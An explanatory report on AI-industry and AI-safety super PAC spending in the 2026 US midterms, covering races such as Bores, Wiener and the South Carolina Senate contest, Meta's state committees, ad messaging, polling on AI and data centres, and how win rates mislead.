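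Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House who was about to join OpenAI, also criticised Leading the Future, writing that it wouldn't be crazy to argue that the group "should have put its weight behind Bores". He suggested that Lasher might do the industry more harm, and Politico pointed to Lasher's support for a data centre moratorium as a difference between the two men. That difference may have been small, since Bores had co-sponsored a New York bill for a one-year pause on new data centres. But Ball's criticism doesn't depend on it, because Leading the Future had targeted a candidate whose most likely replacement was at least as inclined to regulate AI. Lasher won the seat in November with more than 70 per cent of the vote.

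## What did AI money do in other contests involving state lawmakers?

Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in Congress in November 2026. Leading the Future spent nothing against him, although AI policy watchers had expected it to attack him as it had attacked Alex Bores. In contests for state office, most of the AI money came from Meta and Google. Meta committed $65 million to its committees and took back $25 million before election day.

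### Scott Wiener's easier race

Wiener and Bores entered races for safe Democratic seats in the same week of October 2025. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* predicted that the industry's super PACs would target both, because defeating two vocal advocates would send a message to other legislators. Posts on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, urged readers to donate to both. In January, Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch* reported that many of Leading the Future's backers despised Wiener. It called an attack on him "likely just a matter of time".

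The attack never came, and Bores remained the only candidate Leading the Future spent money to defeat.

In San Francisco, the AI money came from the other side. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), a site that tracks campaign filings, reports that Public First Action gave $500,000 to a super PAC called Abundant Future. Abundant Future's backers include the investor Garry Tan and Chris Larsen, who also paid for ads supporting Bores. The super PAC spent $621,000 against Saikat Chakrabarti, one of Wiener's main rivals and a former chief of staff to Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Gazetteer SF reported $500,000 from Public First in support of Wiener. This is probably the same $500,000.

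In California's primaries, the top two candidates advance to the general election regardless of party. Wiener advanced easily on 2 June, as Valdez (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Stave Off the Left in Key California Congressional Primaries*. His November opponent was Connie Chan, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. Nancy Pelosi, who was retiring from the seat, had endorsed Chan, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026).

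In October, Public First Action reportedly put another $3 million behind Wiener. Zhou (2026) noted in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* that this might exceed everything Chan's campaign had raised. Public First's super PACs can't have spent most of it, because by 1 December they had reported spending $3.5 million for all Democrats other than Bores, and at least $2.8 million of that went to four candidates other than Wiener. The nonprofit may have paid another group, as it did in the spring. Nearly all of its support for Wiener is therefore missing from its own super PACs' reports.

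Scott Wiener's campaign made it easy for outside groups to help. *More Information*, on the campaign's website, listed what voters "need to SEE" on television from six weeks before the election, especially in the third and fourth weeks. The list included capping the price of insulin, unmasking immigration agents and passing the country's first AI safety law. A super PAC could legally follow these instructions as long as it didn't consult the campaign.

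A spokesperson for Chan also used the support to accuse her opponent, who wrote two AI safety bills, of having "cozied up to Big AI and corporate money".

Chan conceded on 4 November, Torrez and Seldon (2026) reported in *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*. At least $18 million went toward supporting Wiener, compared with $5 million for Chan, according to Zhou and Gilman (2026) in *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*. Public First Action's reported $3.5 million would be about a fifth of the Wiener total. Wiener would probably have won without it, because he was already the favorite in prediction markets in January and had comfortably advanced from the primary before the $3 million arrived.

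### Why Leading the Future left him alone

Bores started far behind in a crowded field, so he was likely to lose whatever Leading the Future did. Wiener, by contrast, was the front-runner, and the group would have had to push him into third place to eliminate him in June. Failing publicly against the country's best-known AI safety legislator would have made its threats less frightening.

San Francisco also had no obvious candidate for the industry to prefer. Chakrabarti had suggested that Wiener would end up in Big Tech's pocket. Chan was "skeptical" about AI and wanted Congress to limit the jobs lost to it. *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI* (Pho, 2026) found that the two disagreed mainly about how to do it. But the lack of a friendlier candidate can't be the whole explanation, because Leading the Future attacked Bores even though Micah Lasher was no friendlier to the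 industry.

By the time Wiener faced only Chan, Leading the Future had also seen what happened in New York. Sledge found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries, then cut back sharply as public anger grew over data centres and lost jobs. Leading the Future still had enough money to oppose Wiener, but it probably saw little chance of beating him in the spring and little to gain from another public fight in the autumn.

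### Other state legislators who ran for Congress

Manny Rutinel, a Colorado state representative who ran for Congress, co-sponsored the law against algorithmic discrimination that Trump's December 2025 order criticised. Leading the Future spent nothing against him, and the log of filings in *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, which runs to 22 June, lists no money from either network for or against him.

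In Illinois, the crypto super PAC Fairshake spent against two state legislators who had backed technology regulation. La Shawn Ford, who had supported state bills on both AI and crypto, won his House primary despite nearly $2.5 million in Fairshake spending against him, according to Fortune (2026). Robert Peters, who had supported crypto regulation, lost in another district after Fairshake spent about $817,000 against him. Leading the Future's Democratic committee, Think Big, spent $1.4 million there supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., one of his rivals. Peters finished far behind both Jackson and the winner, Donna Miller, so Fairshake's money probably made little difference, according to IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard*.

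The pro-safeguards side also spent money against a state legislator, Briscoe Cain, who had served in the Texas House for nearly a decade when he ran for Congress. Public First's Republican committee, Defending Our Values PAC, spent $98,042 opposing Cain and $636,325 supporting Alexandra Mealer, according to Transformer. Mealer won the run-off by 69 per cent to 31. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that another super PAC, funded by Republican megadonors, ran an ad calling Cain a "liberal lightweight". Public First can't claim much of the credit for Mealer's win because the margin was so large and other groups were involved.

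Public First's committee also spent $1.49 million supporting Carlos De La Cruz, who beat another Texas state representative, John Lujan, by 58 per cent to 42. Its promise to protect state lawmakers covers only those who back AI safeguards, so it does not rule out opposing others.

### Meta's committees

Meta concentrated on state elections while state lawmakers were deciding whether to regulate AI or restrict data centre construction. Its committees supported candidates of both parties. By October, it had scaled back its plans considerably. Its largest committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, returned $22 million in July and August, and its California committee returned $3 million in August, according to *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026), which draws on *New York Times* reporting. A Meta spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and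 would not explain them.

| Committee | Where it worked | Money from Meta | Reported spending on candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Technology Excellence Project | Several states | $45 million, less $22 million returned | No breakdown by candidate |
| META California | California | $20 million, less $3 million returned | About $1.2 million for Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor |
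| Forge the Future | Texas | $1.365 million in February 2026 | Over $1.2 million for Republicans |
| Making Our Tomorrow | Illinois | – | About $750,000 for four Democrats |

Because of the refunds, $65 million is a poor measure of what Meta spent. The first two committees kept $40 million of Meta's gifts between them and may not have spent it all. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Meta also joined Google in funding California Leads, a $10 million super PAC for candidates to the California legislature.

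In Texas, Forge the Future spent the most on supporting Kelly Hancock, a candidate for comptroller, the state's chief financial officer. It spent roughly $495,000 on him, nearly 40 per cent of its spending on candidates in that period, according to Texas Scorecard. Its other main beneficiaries were Republicans running for the Texas Senate. Meta had a direct business interest in the state, since it owns data centre campuses there and The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Texas officials had clashed over whether to regulate such sites.

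The Illinois committee did badly. Paul Kendrick won the Democratic nomination for a Chicago seat in the state legislature, but Aja Kearney, Adam Braun and the incumbent state representative Jaime Andrade all lost.

Illinois filings support the account that Meta spent $750,000 on four races in the state. The log in *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, which uses records from the Illinois State Board of Elections, shows five rounds of ads and mailings in March, each covering the same four races. It puts Meta's total spending in Texas and Illinois at $1.9 million, which leaves about $700,000 for Illinois after subtracting the Texas money.

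Meta-backed candidates won one of four races, but four races are too few to prove that Meta's support was useless or harmful, and Meta may have chosen close ones. A committee funded by the betting companies DraftKings and FanDuel supported ten candidates in Illinois legislative races, and seven won. The three who lost, Andrade, Kearney and Braun, also had Meta's support. The betting companies had a better record partly because they supported incumbents. Think Big won one of its two congressional races in the state, so AI-industry committees won two of six races there. As Brown (2026) wrote for the Associated Press, the AI and crypto industries had "spent big and lost often", though crypto lost far more money than AI did.

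### Governors and friendly legislators

In Florida's race for governor, Leading the Future and Public First both supported Byron Donalds, a Republican member of Congress and the front-runner for his party's nomination. Leading the Future, which wants federal law to preempt state AI laws, pledged $5 million to help him. Public First ran ads citing his apparent opposition to preemption. Donalds had also announced a federal bill to regulate data centres. One of the networks may have misjudged him, or both may have wanted the goodwill of a likely governor more than agreement on every issue.

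After Marsha Blackburn helped kill the moratorium on state AI laws in the Senate, Public First endorsed her for governor of Tennessee with an ad campaign costing at least $100,000. In Kansas, Leading the Future spent $800,000 supporting Ty Masterson, the president of the state Senate, who won the Republican primary for governor in August.

Leading the Future also endorsed 18 candidates for state legislatures, all Republicans, in Arizona, Florida, Georgia, Michigan, Mississippi, Pennsylvania, Texas and Utah. The list included nobody from New York, California, Illinois or Ohio, the four states where the group had promised to start. Zac Moffatt, who co-leads the group, said that states "play a critical role in getting this right", but his spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Jenkins that AI policy belonged at the federal level. The two statements are consistent if Leading the Future wants state legislators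 mostly to refrain from regulating AI.

### Cheap to influence, hard to track

In the Texas comptroller's race, Meta's committee spent about $495,000 on Hancock, less than 2 per cent of the $29 million that AI groups spent on Bores's primary in Manhattan. Yet the comptroller collects taxes for a state of more than 30 million people and administers its sales tax exemption for data centres. A company that builds data centres might reasonably care more about that office than about one of 435 House seats.

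State legislative races cost even less. Making Our Tomorrow spent an average of less than $190,000 on each of its four Illinois races. An Illinois House district has about 109,000 residents, a seventh as many as a congressional district, so each mailing costs less and local news coverage is often thin. The Illinois results show that these races can still be hard to win.

The support for Hancock was fairly easy to trace because the committee's full name was "Forge the Future Project with Meta" and it reported its donor and spending to Texas. But those records were not in the FEC's database, so anyone tracking Meta's spending across the country has to search each state's records separately, and some states publish spending only in bulk filings.

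Leading the Future's support for its 18 legislative candidates is much harder to trace. According to the log of filings, which put the number at 16 in May, the group ran "paid awareness campaigns" through its nonprofit, Build American AI. These count as issue ads rather than election spending, so they don't appear in the state committees' filings, and how much the group spent on each candidate is unknown.

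Even dedicated trackers differ in which spending they capture. In June, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* described Meta's two largest committees as dormant, but it used only federal, Texas and Illinois records and could have missed activity elsewhere. In August, Jenkins reported that the Tech Oversight Project had counted a much larger total, more than $20 million in AI money for state contests, mostly in Alabama, California, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, Ohio, South Dakota and Texas.

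That is the best available total, but it is rough. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against big technology companies, and money that has "flowed" to state races may include sums that committees had received but not yet spent. The spending described here for Texas, Illinois, Becerra and Masterson adds up to only about $4 million, or $9 million if Leading the Future paid its whole pledge to Donalds. The count also stopped in August, before most general-election advertising. By then AI groups had spent $55.5 million on federal races, so even if the full $20 million had been spent, state contests made up only about a quarter of the combined total.

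## Why did the ads say so little about AI?

Most of the ads that Leading the Future and Public First bought in 2026 did not mention AI. They were about Donald Trump, immigration, law enforcement and the cost of living. Both networks wanted to elect allies, and the polls gave them little reason to think that talking about AI would help much. Voters distrusted the technology but cared more about other issues.

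### What the ads said

In a study for the investigative outlet Bellingcat, Koltai examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that both networks ran ads supporting or criticizing Trump depending on the audience. Think Big, Leading the Future's committee for Democratic races, told voters in Utah that Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA". American Mission, its Republican committee, called Chris Gober of Texas a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees did much the same within Texas, running one ad for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and another for the Democrat Colin Allred. None of the four ads mentioned AI.

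An American Mission ad for Jessica Steinmann, another Texas Republican, came a little closer to mentioning AI. It promised that she would "promote and advance American innovation", back the police and make life more affordable. NewsTimes' *I got crushed* (2026) likewise reports that both networks largely avoided the subject.

The big exception was the Democratic primary in Manhattan. Think Big's first ad there attacked Alex Bores's AI safety law, although the group spent more on an ad linking him to immigration raids.

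Anyone can look up many of these ads. Google publishes the political ads it carries, and The Tech Oversight Project's *AI Super PACs* (2026) collects ads from ten committees, though it can't catalogue every digital ad. Google's archive lists each ad under the committee that paid for it, so a viewer has to know already that Think Big and American Mission have the same donors.

### Chris Gober's primary

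Gober, an Austin lawyer who had worked for Elon Musk's super PAC, ran for the seat of Michael McCaul, a retiring Republican. American Mission spent about $747,000 supporting him before the March primary. About half of that, $372,000, went to airing a single ad, according to The Texas Tribune. The ad called him a "Trump conservative" who "knows how to win a fight". It came closest to mentioning AI in a line about his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China".

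American Mission paid for almost half of all the advertising on Gober's behalf. Voters who saw the ad learned that he was close to Trump, who had endorsed him, while Gober could learn from the campaign finance filings that a network that wanted light AI regulation had been his biggest or nearly his biggest advertiser.

Public First's support for Alexandra Mealer, also in Texas, shows what voters can miss when ads leave out AI. Mealer told the Tribune that she wanted "clear, uniform regulations across the country" and looked forward to helping turn Trump's AI framework into law. That framework urges Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", while Public First opposes overriding state laws without a strong federal standard. Mealer also said she wanted safeguards, and she may have reassured the group in private, but based on her public statements, Leading the Future could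 have supported her just as easily.

### Why a single-issue group talks about other issues

A super PAC that cares only about AI still has to win over voters who care about other issues. Suppose an ad reaches 20,000 undecided Republican primary voters. If one in ten would choose a candidate for being close to Trump, and one in a hundred for favoring a national AI law, an ad about Trump gains 2,000 votes and an ad about AI gains 200. A candidate who wins has the same reason to be grateful to the super PAC whichever ad it ran. An ad about AI might even lose votes for Leading the Future's candidates, since most people want more AI regulation than the group does.

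The donors' main audience is often other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that these groups' strategies are "partly about sending a signal to other politicians". A threat to legislators, or a promise to protect them, can work even if no voter notices it. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Tribune that candidates usually notice who is spending on their behalf, and that lawmakers may come to fear angering an industry that spends heavily.

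The groups may not need gratitude or fear. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks they mostly pick candidates who already agree with them. "The strategy is to elect kindred spirits," he told the Tribune. Once a group has found such a candidate, it only needs ads that help the candidate win, whatever their subject.

Few voters knew who these groups were. *The midterms' new big players are pushing agendas* (Doherty, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reported on a Politico poll of 2,035 adults, taken in April by the polling firm Public First, which is not the political group of that name. Only 9 per cent had heard of Leading the Future, according to an AI-written summary by Guavy, and 3 per cent had heard of Fairshake, the crypto super PAC it copied. Fairshake had nonetheless become one of the most feared groups in Washington. A little-known group can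 also more easily call one candidate a MAGA warrior and praise another for fighting MAGA.

Public First's silence on AI is harder to explain, because most voters agree with the group about regulation. Its nonprofit arm wanted AI policy to become a standard campaign topic, and ads about Trump don't further that goal. They also make a win less useful. If a candidate wins after a month of ads about AI safety, other politicians may conclude that the issue is popular, but after ads about Trump they can conclude only that Public First has money. The group probably avoided the subject because it needed its candidates to win first and didn't think ads about AI would get them elected.

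### What voters thought about AI

The best-documented poll is by NBC News (2026), whose pollsters published the full questionnaire. Blue Rose Research, which tests how political messages affect support for Democrats, published results in *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026).

| Poll | Date and sample | Question, in short | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News | 27 February – 3 March 2026; 1,000 registered voters | Do the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, or the risks the benefits? | Risks 57%, benefits 34% |
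| Blue Rose Research | 22–25 January 2026; 8,559 people online | Are you optimistic or pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society? | Pessimistic 39%, optimistic 18% |
| Blue Rose Research | Same survey | Are you optimistic or pessimistic about the future development of AI? | Optimistic 44%, pessimistic 41% |
| Blue Rose Research | Same survey | If AI became more intelligent than humans, would it be mostly beneficial or harmful? | Harmful 69%, beneficial 17% |

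The wording matters a great deal. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, accuses Blue Rose of burying the nearly even split on AI's future and leading with a "science-fiction hypothetical" about superintelligence. The criticism of the presentation is fair. But the paper describes the even split as "actual public sentiment", even though pessimists outnumbered optimists by two to one on a very similar question in the same survey.

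Questions that mention AI may also produce some of the worry they measure. In March, Blue Rose asked 6,594 people whether they were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI in the next year, and 56 per cent were. Only 52 per cent were concerned about themselves or a relative losing a job for any reason. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because losing a job for any reason includes losing one to AI.

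By the autumn the mood was, if anything, worse. A CNN poll in September found that more than 75 per cent of people had fears and concerns about AI's growth, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). Rouhandeh doesn't give the exact question, so we can't tell from this figure how much opinion had changed since NBC's poll.

### Why an unpopular technology may decide few votes

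Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues by importance, although AI's importance had risen more than any other issue's over the past year. It used a "maxdiff experiment", which ranks many items by having people choose repeatedly from short lists, and asked which issue was the most important facing America today (Blue Rose Research, *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution*, 2026). By March, AI ranked 30th out of 40.

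NBC's pollsters didn't offer AI as an option when they asked voters for the most important issue facing the country. Inflation and threats to democracy led with 26 per cent each. Respondents could name an issue that wasn't listed, but only 1 per cent did.

Even voters who fear AI will vote on something else if they see no difference between the candidates on it. When NBC asked which party would deal better with AI, 19 per cent chose the Democrats and 20 per cent the Republicans. Another 24 per cent thought they would be about the same, and 33 per cent thought neither would do a good job. The problem is worse in a primary, where the candidates may agree on AI, as Bores and Micah Lasher did.

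An issue can still matter in a close race. In a hypothetical House district with 300,000 voters, 57 per cent, or 171,000, think AI's risks outweigh its benefits. If one in fifty of them switched from the Republican to the Democrat because of AI, 3,420 votes would change sides. Each switch moves the margin by two votes, so the margin would shift by 6,840 votes, or about 2.3 percentage points. That could decide a competitive race, but it would be unlikely to change the result in a safe seat, where AI groups did most of their spending.

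Tomorrow Together, the Democratic-leaning group on the pro-safeguards side, tried this in late October. It put $4 million into ads against four House Republicans in Wisconsin, Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan (Curi, 2026, *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*). The ads attacked them for voting to block state AI laws. That vote was on the whole 2025 budget bill, but the bill passed by a single vote, so any of the four could have stopped it.

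Tomorrow Together's own polls in the four districts found that voters trusted Democrats more than Republicans to hold AI executives accountable, by 7 to 10 points. Majorities also said that a candidate's position on AI mattered to their vote, though that is easy to say to a pollster, and the group had an interest in the answer. Blue Rose had earlier tested over 1,000 videos in survey experiments and found that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. But people watched these videos as part of a survey, which is very different from seeing an ad among dozens of others in October. One sample script also warned that AI would eliminate 75 per cent of jobs within five years, a figure that ITIF says has no credible basis.

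### The influencer campaign

Leading the Future talked to the public about AI mostly through its nonprofit, Build American AI, and separately from its campaigns for candidates. Taylor Lorenz reported in *WIRED* that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread the nonprofit's message that China's AI progress was a threat. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) reprints parts of her article. At $5,000 each, the $10 million Build American AI had planned to spend on advertising would buy 2,000 videos.

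Lorenz learned of the campaign when SM4, the agency running it, invited her to take part. Several other creators confirmed receiving similar offers. In the sample text, the speaker worried that China might get her and her children's personal data and take American jobs. It ended, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!"

Two influencers who mostly post about family life, Megan Linke and Uche Madson, published videos in the spring about why America should keep building AI. Madson had 412,000 followers on Instagram. Both labelled their posts as advertisements but didn't name the advertiser. Viewers could tell that someone had paid, but not that it was a nonprofit tied to a super PAC backed by investors in AI companies, so the Tech Oversight Project is only partly right to call the ads "undisclosed".

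The choice of influencers shows whom the group thought it had to persuade. It started with left-leaning women who post about family and lifestyle and, according to a briefing document, wanted to expand to left-leaning political commentators, business figures and men's lifestyle accounts. The mention of jobs was probably deliberate too. When Blue Rose asked people to choose between helping workers who lose their jobs to AI and helping American companies outcompete the world, 58 per cent chose the workers and 20 per cent the companies. Blue Rose worded the question to say that the companies might profit while eliminating American jobs, which surely pushed people towards the first answer. Build American AI avoided the choice in its script by presenting competition with China as a way to protect jobs.

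### How data centres became the AI issue

Most voters will never read an AI company's safety framework, but they may live near a proposed data centre. They can see such a building, worry about its water use and blame it for their electricity bill. They can also press local officials to block it, since those officials often have to approve the project.

Opinion on data centres changed quickly. A September 2025 Heatmap poll found the public evenly split, with 44 per cent in favor, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*. Gallup later found that seven in ten Americans opposed building data centres in their area, Rouhandeh reports. People gave mostly practical reasons. In a poll cited in Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*, 18 per cent named water, 18 per cent energy use and 15 per cent higher utility bills.

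Opposition to data centres unites voters only up to a point, although *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, by Desjardins and Anderson, describes it as unifying. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports a July poll for Politico, again by the polling firm Public First, in which 53 per cent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters opposed a data centre within three miles of their home, against 33 per cent of Trump's. Both figures are well below Gallup's, so the level of opposition measured depends partly on how pollsters ask the question.

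Politicians noticed the public's dislike of data centres. As Ohio's lieutenant governor, Jon Husted had welcomed data centres to the state, but as a senator in 2026 he sponsored a bill to stop households from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need. In South Carolina, an attack ad called a senator "Data Center Darline" and criticised her for having the industry's support. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

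Even so, data centres were rarely anyone's main reason to vote. In Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026), 84 per cent of the 1,100 likely voters surveyed in July named democracy, the economy, immigration or health care as the top issue. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 1 per cent of voters asked to describe their feelings about AI talked about preventing data centres. Another 1 per cent mentioned science-fiction fears, and 10 per cent said they were afraid or called AI dangerous.

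The backlash helped people worried about frontier models by making the industry's support a liability and giving politicians of both parties a reason to distance themselves from it. It may also have made preemption easier to attack. In Tomorrow Together's polls, efforts to block state AI laws worried voters more than data centres did, which suggests that some of the anger was about who gets to regulate the companies.

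But the remedies for data centres' effects differ from the remedies for dangerous models. A company can pay for its own power lines, use less water and still release a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. A legislator can vote for cheaper electricity and tell voters he has stood up to AI without regulating the models. A moratorium on data centres could slow frontier development by limiting computing power, but only if companies couldn't build elsewhere, and it wouldn't require them to test their models.

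Congress can also easily separate the two causes. The preemption bill that Trump's December 2025 order requested would spare state rules on data centres, but not necessarily those on frontier safety. Voters angry about data centres would have little reason to oppose such a bill, and safety advocates would lose their largest group of potential allies. Few voters were thinking about frontier safety to begin with, so data centres had not displaced it. The greater risk for advocates was that politicians would treat the data centre problem as the AI problem and consider it solved once electricity bills came down.

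## Did the spending win elections?

Most of the candidates whom AI super PACs supported in 2026 won, but most of them would probably have won without the help. Leading the Future lost its biggest bet of the general election, a Senate race in South Carolina. Public First lost few races, but it had spent more than half its money on one of them, Alex Bores's primary in Manhattan. AI groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Molly White's tracker, cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That averages about $1.2 million per seat, although Bores's primary alone accounted for more than a third of that money.

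### Good primaries, bad November

Both networks did well in the primaries. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, according to a CNBC article reposted by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Two had not yet faced voters, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. of Illinois had lost. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. Win records like these shaped the early press coverage. In April, *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw, 2026) reported that industry groups had won nearly every race they had put money into.

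November went much worse for them. Democrats won control of Congress, as Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, published the morning after the election, White (2026) reviewed the 12 competitive races with crypto or AI money that already had a clear winner. AI groups had spent money on nine of them, some of it in the primaries.

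| Race | AI group and what it spent | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $5.2 million for Darline Graham (R) | Annie Andrews (D) |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her in the general election | Don Davis (D) |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Shomari Figures (D) |
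| Colorado, 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); You Can Push Back, $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in his primary | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | Pete Ricketts (R) |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Troy Jackson (D) |
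| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Josh Turek (D) |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Adam Hamilton (D) |

Leading the Future lost both of its races on this list. Public First got the result it wanted in two of its three races. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group which White lists separately from the two networks, lost all four of its races.

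Democrats won eight of the nine races, so predicting a Democratic win in every race, without considering AI money, would have been wrong only once. Public First opposed Evans in a year when many Republicans lost, so his defeat is weak evidence that its $600,000 mattered. The same goes for Guardrails Alliance and Buckhout.

Three more of Leading the Future's candidates were in races still too close to call that morning: Aaron Flint in Montana, Jay Feely in Arizona and Jimmy Gomez in California. When the super PAC network announced its support for Flint before his primary, Fox News described his district as reliably Republican.

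### The Senate race in South Carolina

Senator Lindsey Graham had already won the Republican nomination for another term when he died on 11 July. The governor appointed his sister, Darline Graham, to the seat. Trump endorsed her, and she won an August run-off for the nomination with 52.5 per cent of the vote. American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican committee, had spent $374,286 supporting her brother and then spent money on her in the run-off and the general election, according to Citation Needed.

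This looked like another safe investment until the polls tightened. Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024, no Democrat had won a Senate race there since 1998, and early forecasts showed Republicans holding the seat easily. Building the Future, a committee the network set up late in the campaign, accounted for about $2.5 million of the $5.2 million total. Reports in the first two days after the election gave lower totals, $4.1 million in White's and $4.8 million in Stan's, probably because the last filings had not yet come in.

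Andrews, a pediatrician, won by 51.1 per cent to 46.6. Graham would have needed about 46,000 of Andrews's voters to switch to her.

Leading the Future's network probably spent too little on Graham's race to matter much in either direction. Its spending was about $2.50 per voter, compared with roughly $270 per voter from all the AI groups in Manhattan. The industry's support did help Andrews attack Graham as "Data Center Darline", but her loss had other possible causes. She had faced questions about her qualifications, and Democrats took eight Senate seats in states that Trump had carried in 2024, though the network spent millions in only one of them.

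### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future modelled itself on the crypto super PAC Fairshake, which reported an impressive record after a bad election. Fairshake's spokesman told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92 per cent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) separated the easy races from the hard ones.

| Fairshake's races in 2026 | Races | Wins | Win rate |
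|---|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was the favorite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| White's total | 92 | 84 | 91% |
| Fairshake's own total | 93 | 86 | 92% |

White's total differs slightly from Fairshake's, but the two overall win rates are almost the same. They mostly measure how many easy races the group entered. If Fairshake had given $10,000 to each of another 74 sure winners, its win rate on White's count would have risen from 91 to 95 per cent without changing any result.

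Fairshake's candidates won ten of the 18 competitive races, which is little better than chance. Eighteen coin tosses produce at least ten heads about 41 per cent of the time. The money may still have helped, because some of its candidates may have started slightly behind, but these results give no evidence that Fairshake can decide close elections.

The record looks even worse when measured in dollars instead of races, because hard races cost more. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to help candidates who lost. Fairshake did best in primaries. Of the $48.5 million that crypto groups together put into competitive primaries and run-offs, $30.8 million backed winners. In competitive general elections, Fairshake lost three races out of four.

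The most expensive loss was in Ohio. In 2024, Fairshake spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown. After he lost, it announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". In 2026, Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat and won, although the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him. The comparison is imperfect because he faced a different opponent. But he lost in a good year for Republicans and won in a bad one, despite the higher spending against him, which suggests that Fairshake claimed too much credit in 2024.

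### The same test for the AI networks

White's tracker counts a race as a success if the candidate a group supported won or the candidate it opposed lost, according to Citation Needed's *Elections*. White's *Election results* reports that, by that definition, crypto and AI groups succeeded in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats (91 per cent), but only 72 per cent of their money supported winners or opposed losers.

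For the two AI networks, the difference between counting races and counting dollars depends mostly on Bores.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Supported candidates who had won their primaries by the summer | 25 of 26 | 10 of 11 |
| Wanted result in competitive November races called by the next morning | 0 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Total spending on federal candidates | $37.6 million | $26.4 million |
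| Spent on the losing side (minimum) | $7.1 million (19%) | $16 million (61%) |
| The same, without the Bores race | $7.1 million of $29.4 million (24%) | $1 million of $11.4 million (8%) |

Leading the Future's $7.1 million went to Graham, Jackson and Buckhout. Public First's $16 million went to Bores and Marques. Both sums are minimums because they exclude the uncalled races and any less prominent losses.

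Measured by dollars, Leading the Future has a much better record than Public First if the Bores race counts, and a worse one if it doesn't. Counting the race as a normal win is hard to justify, because the candidate who beat Bores had co-sponsored the law that made Bores a target. But leaving it out makes Public First's record look better than it was, since the group chose to spend $15 million there.

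The early scores also counted Buckhout and Marques as winners after their primaries, but both lost in November. Public First spent nearly $1 million on Marques and ended up with no ally in that seat.

Some victories don't help compare the two networks, because both backed the winner. Public First spent $808,000 supporting Kevin Hern for the Senate in Oklahoma, and Leading the Future spent $473,000. Hern's actions on AI will probably satisfy only one of them.

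### Why so little money went to close races

Using federal filings and independent race ratings, Sledge found that contested general-election races had received only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending by 26 October. The share was low partly because the networks had already spent $50.7 million on primaries. According to Bot Mutiny, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general elections by then, and Public First about $1.1 million. Five per cent of the total is roughly $3 million, so about a third of the general-election money went to contested races. The count also excludes the last week of the campaign, when Leading the Future spent more.

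Even so, these were small sums for a network that had $34 million in the bank. Sledge says the industry retreated after learning how much the public disliked AI. The timing fits that explanation. According to Stan, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. On election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. A candidate in a close race had good reason to fear an ad that an opponent could trace to AI investors.

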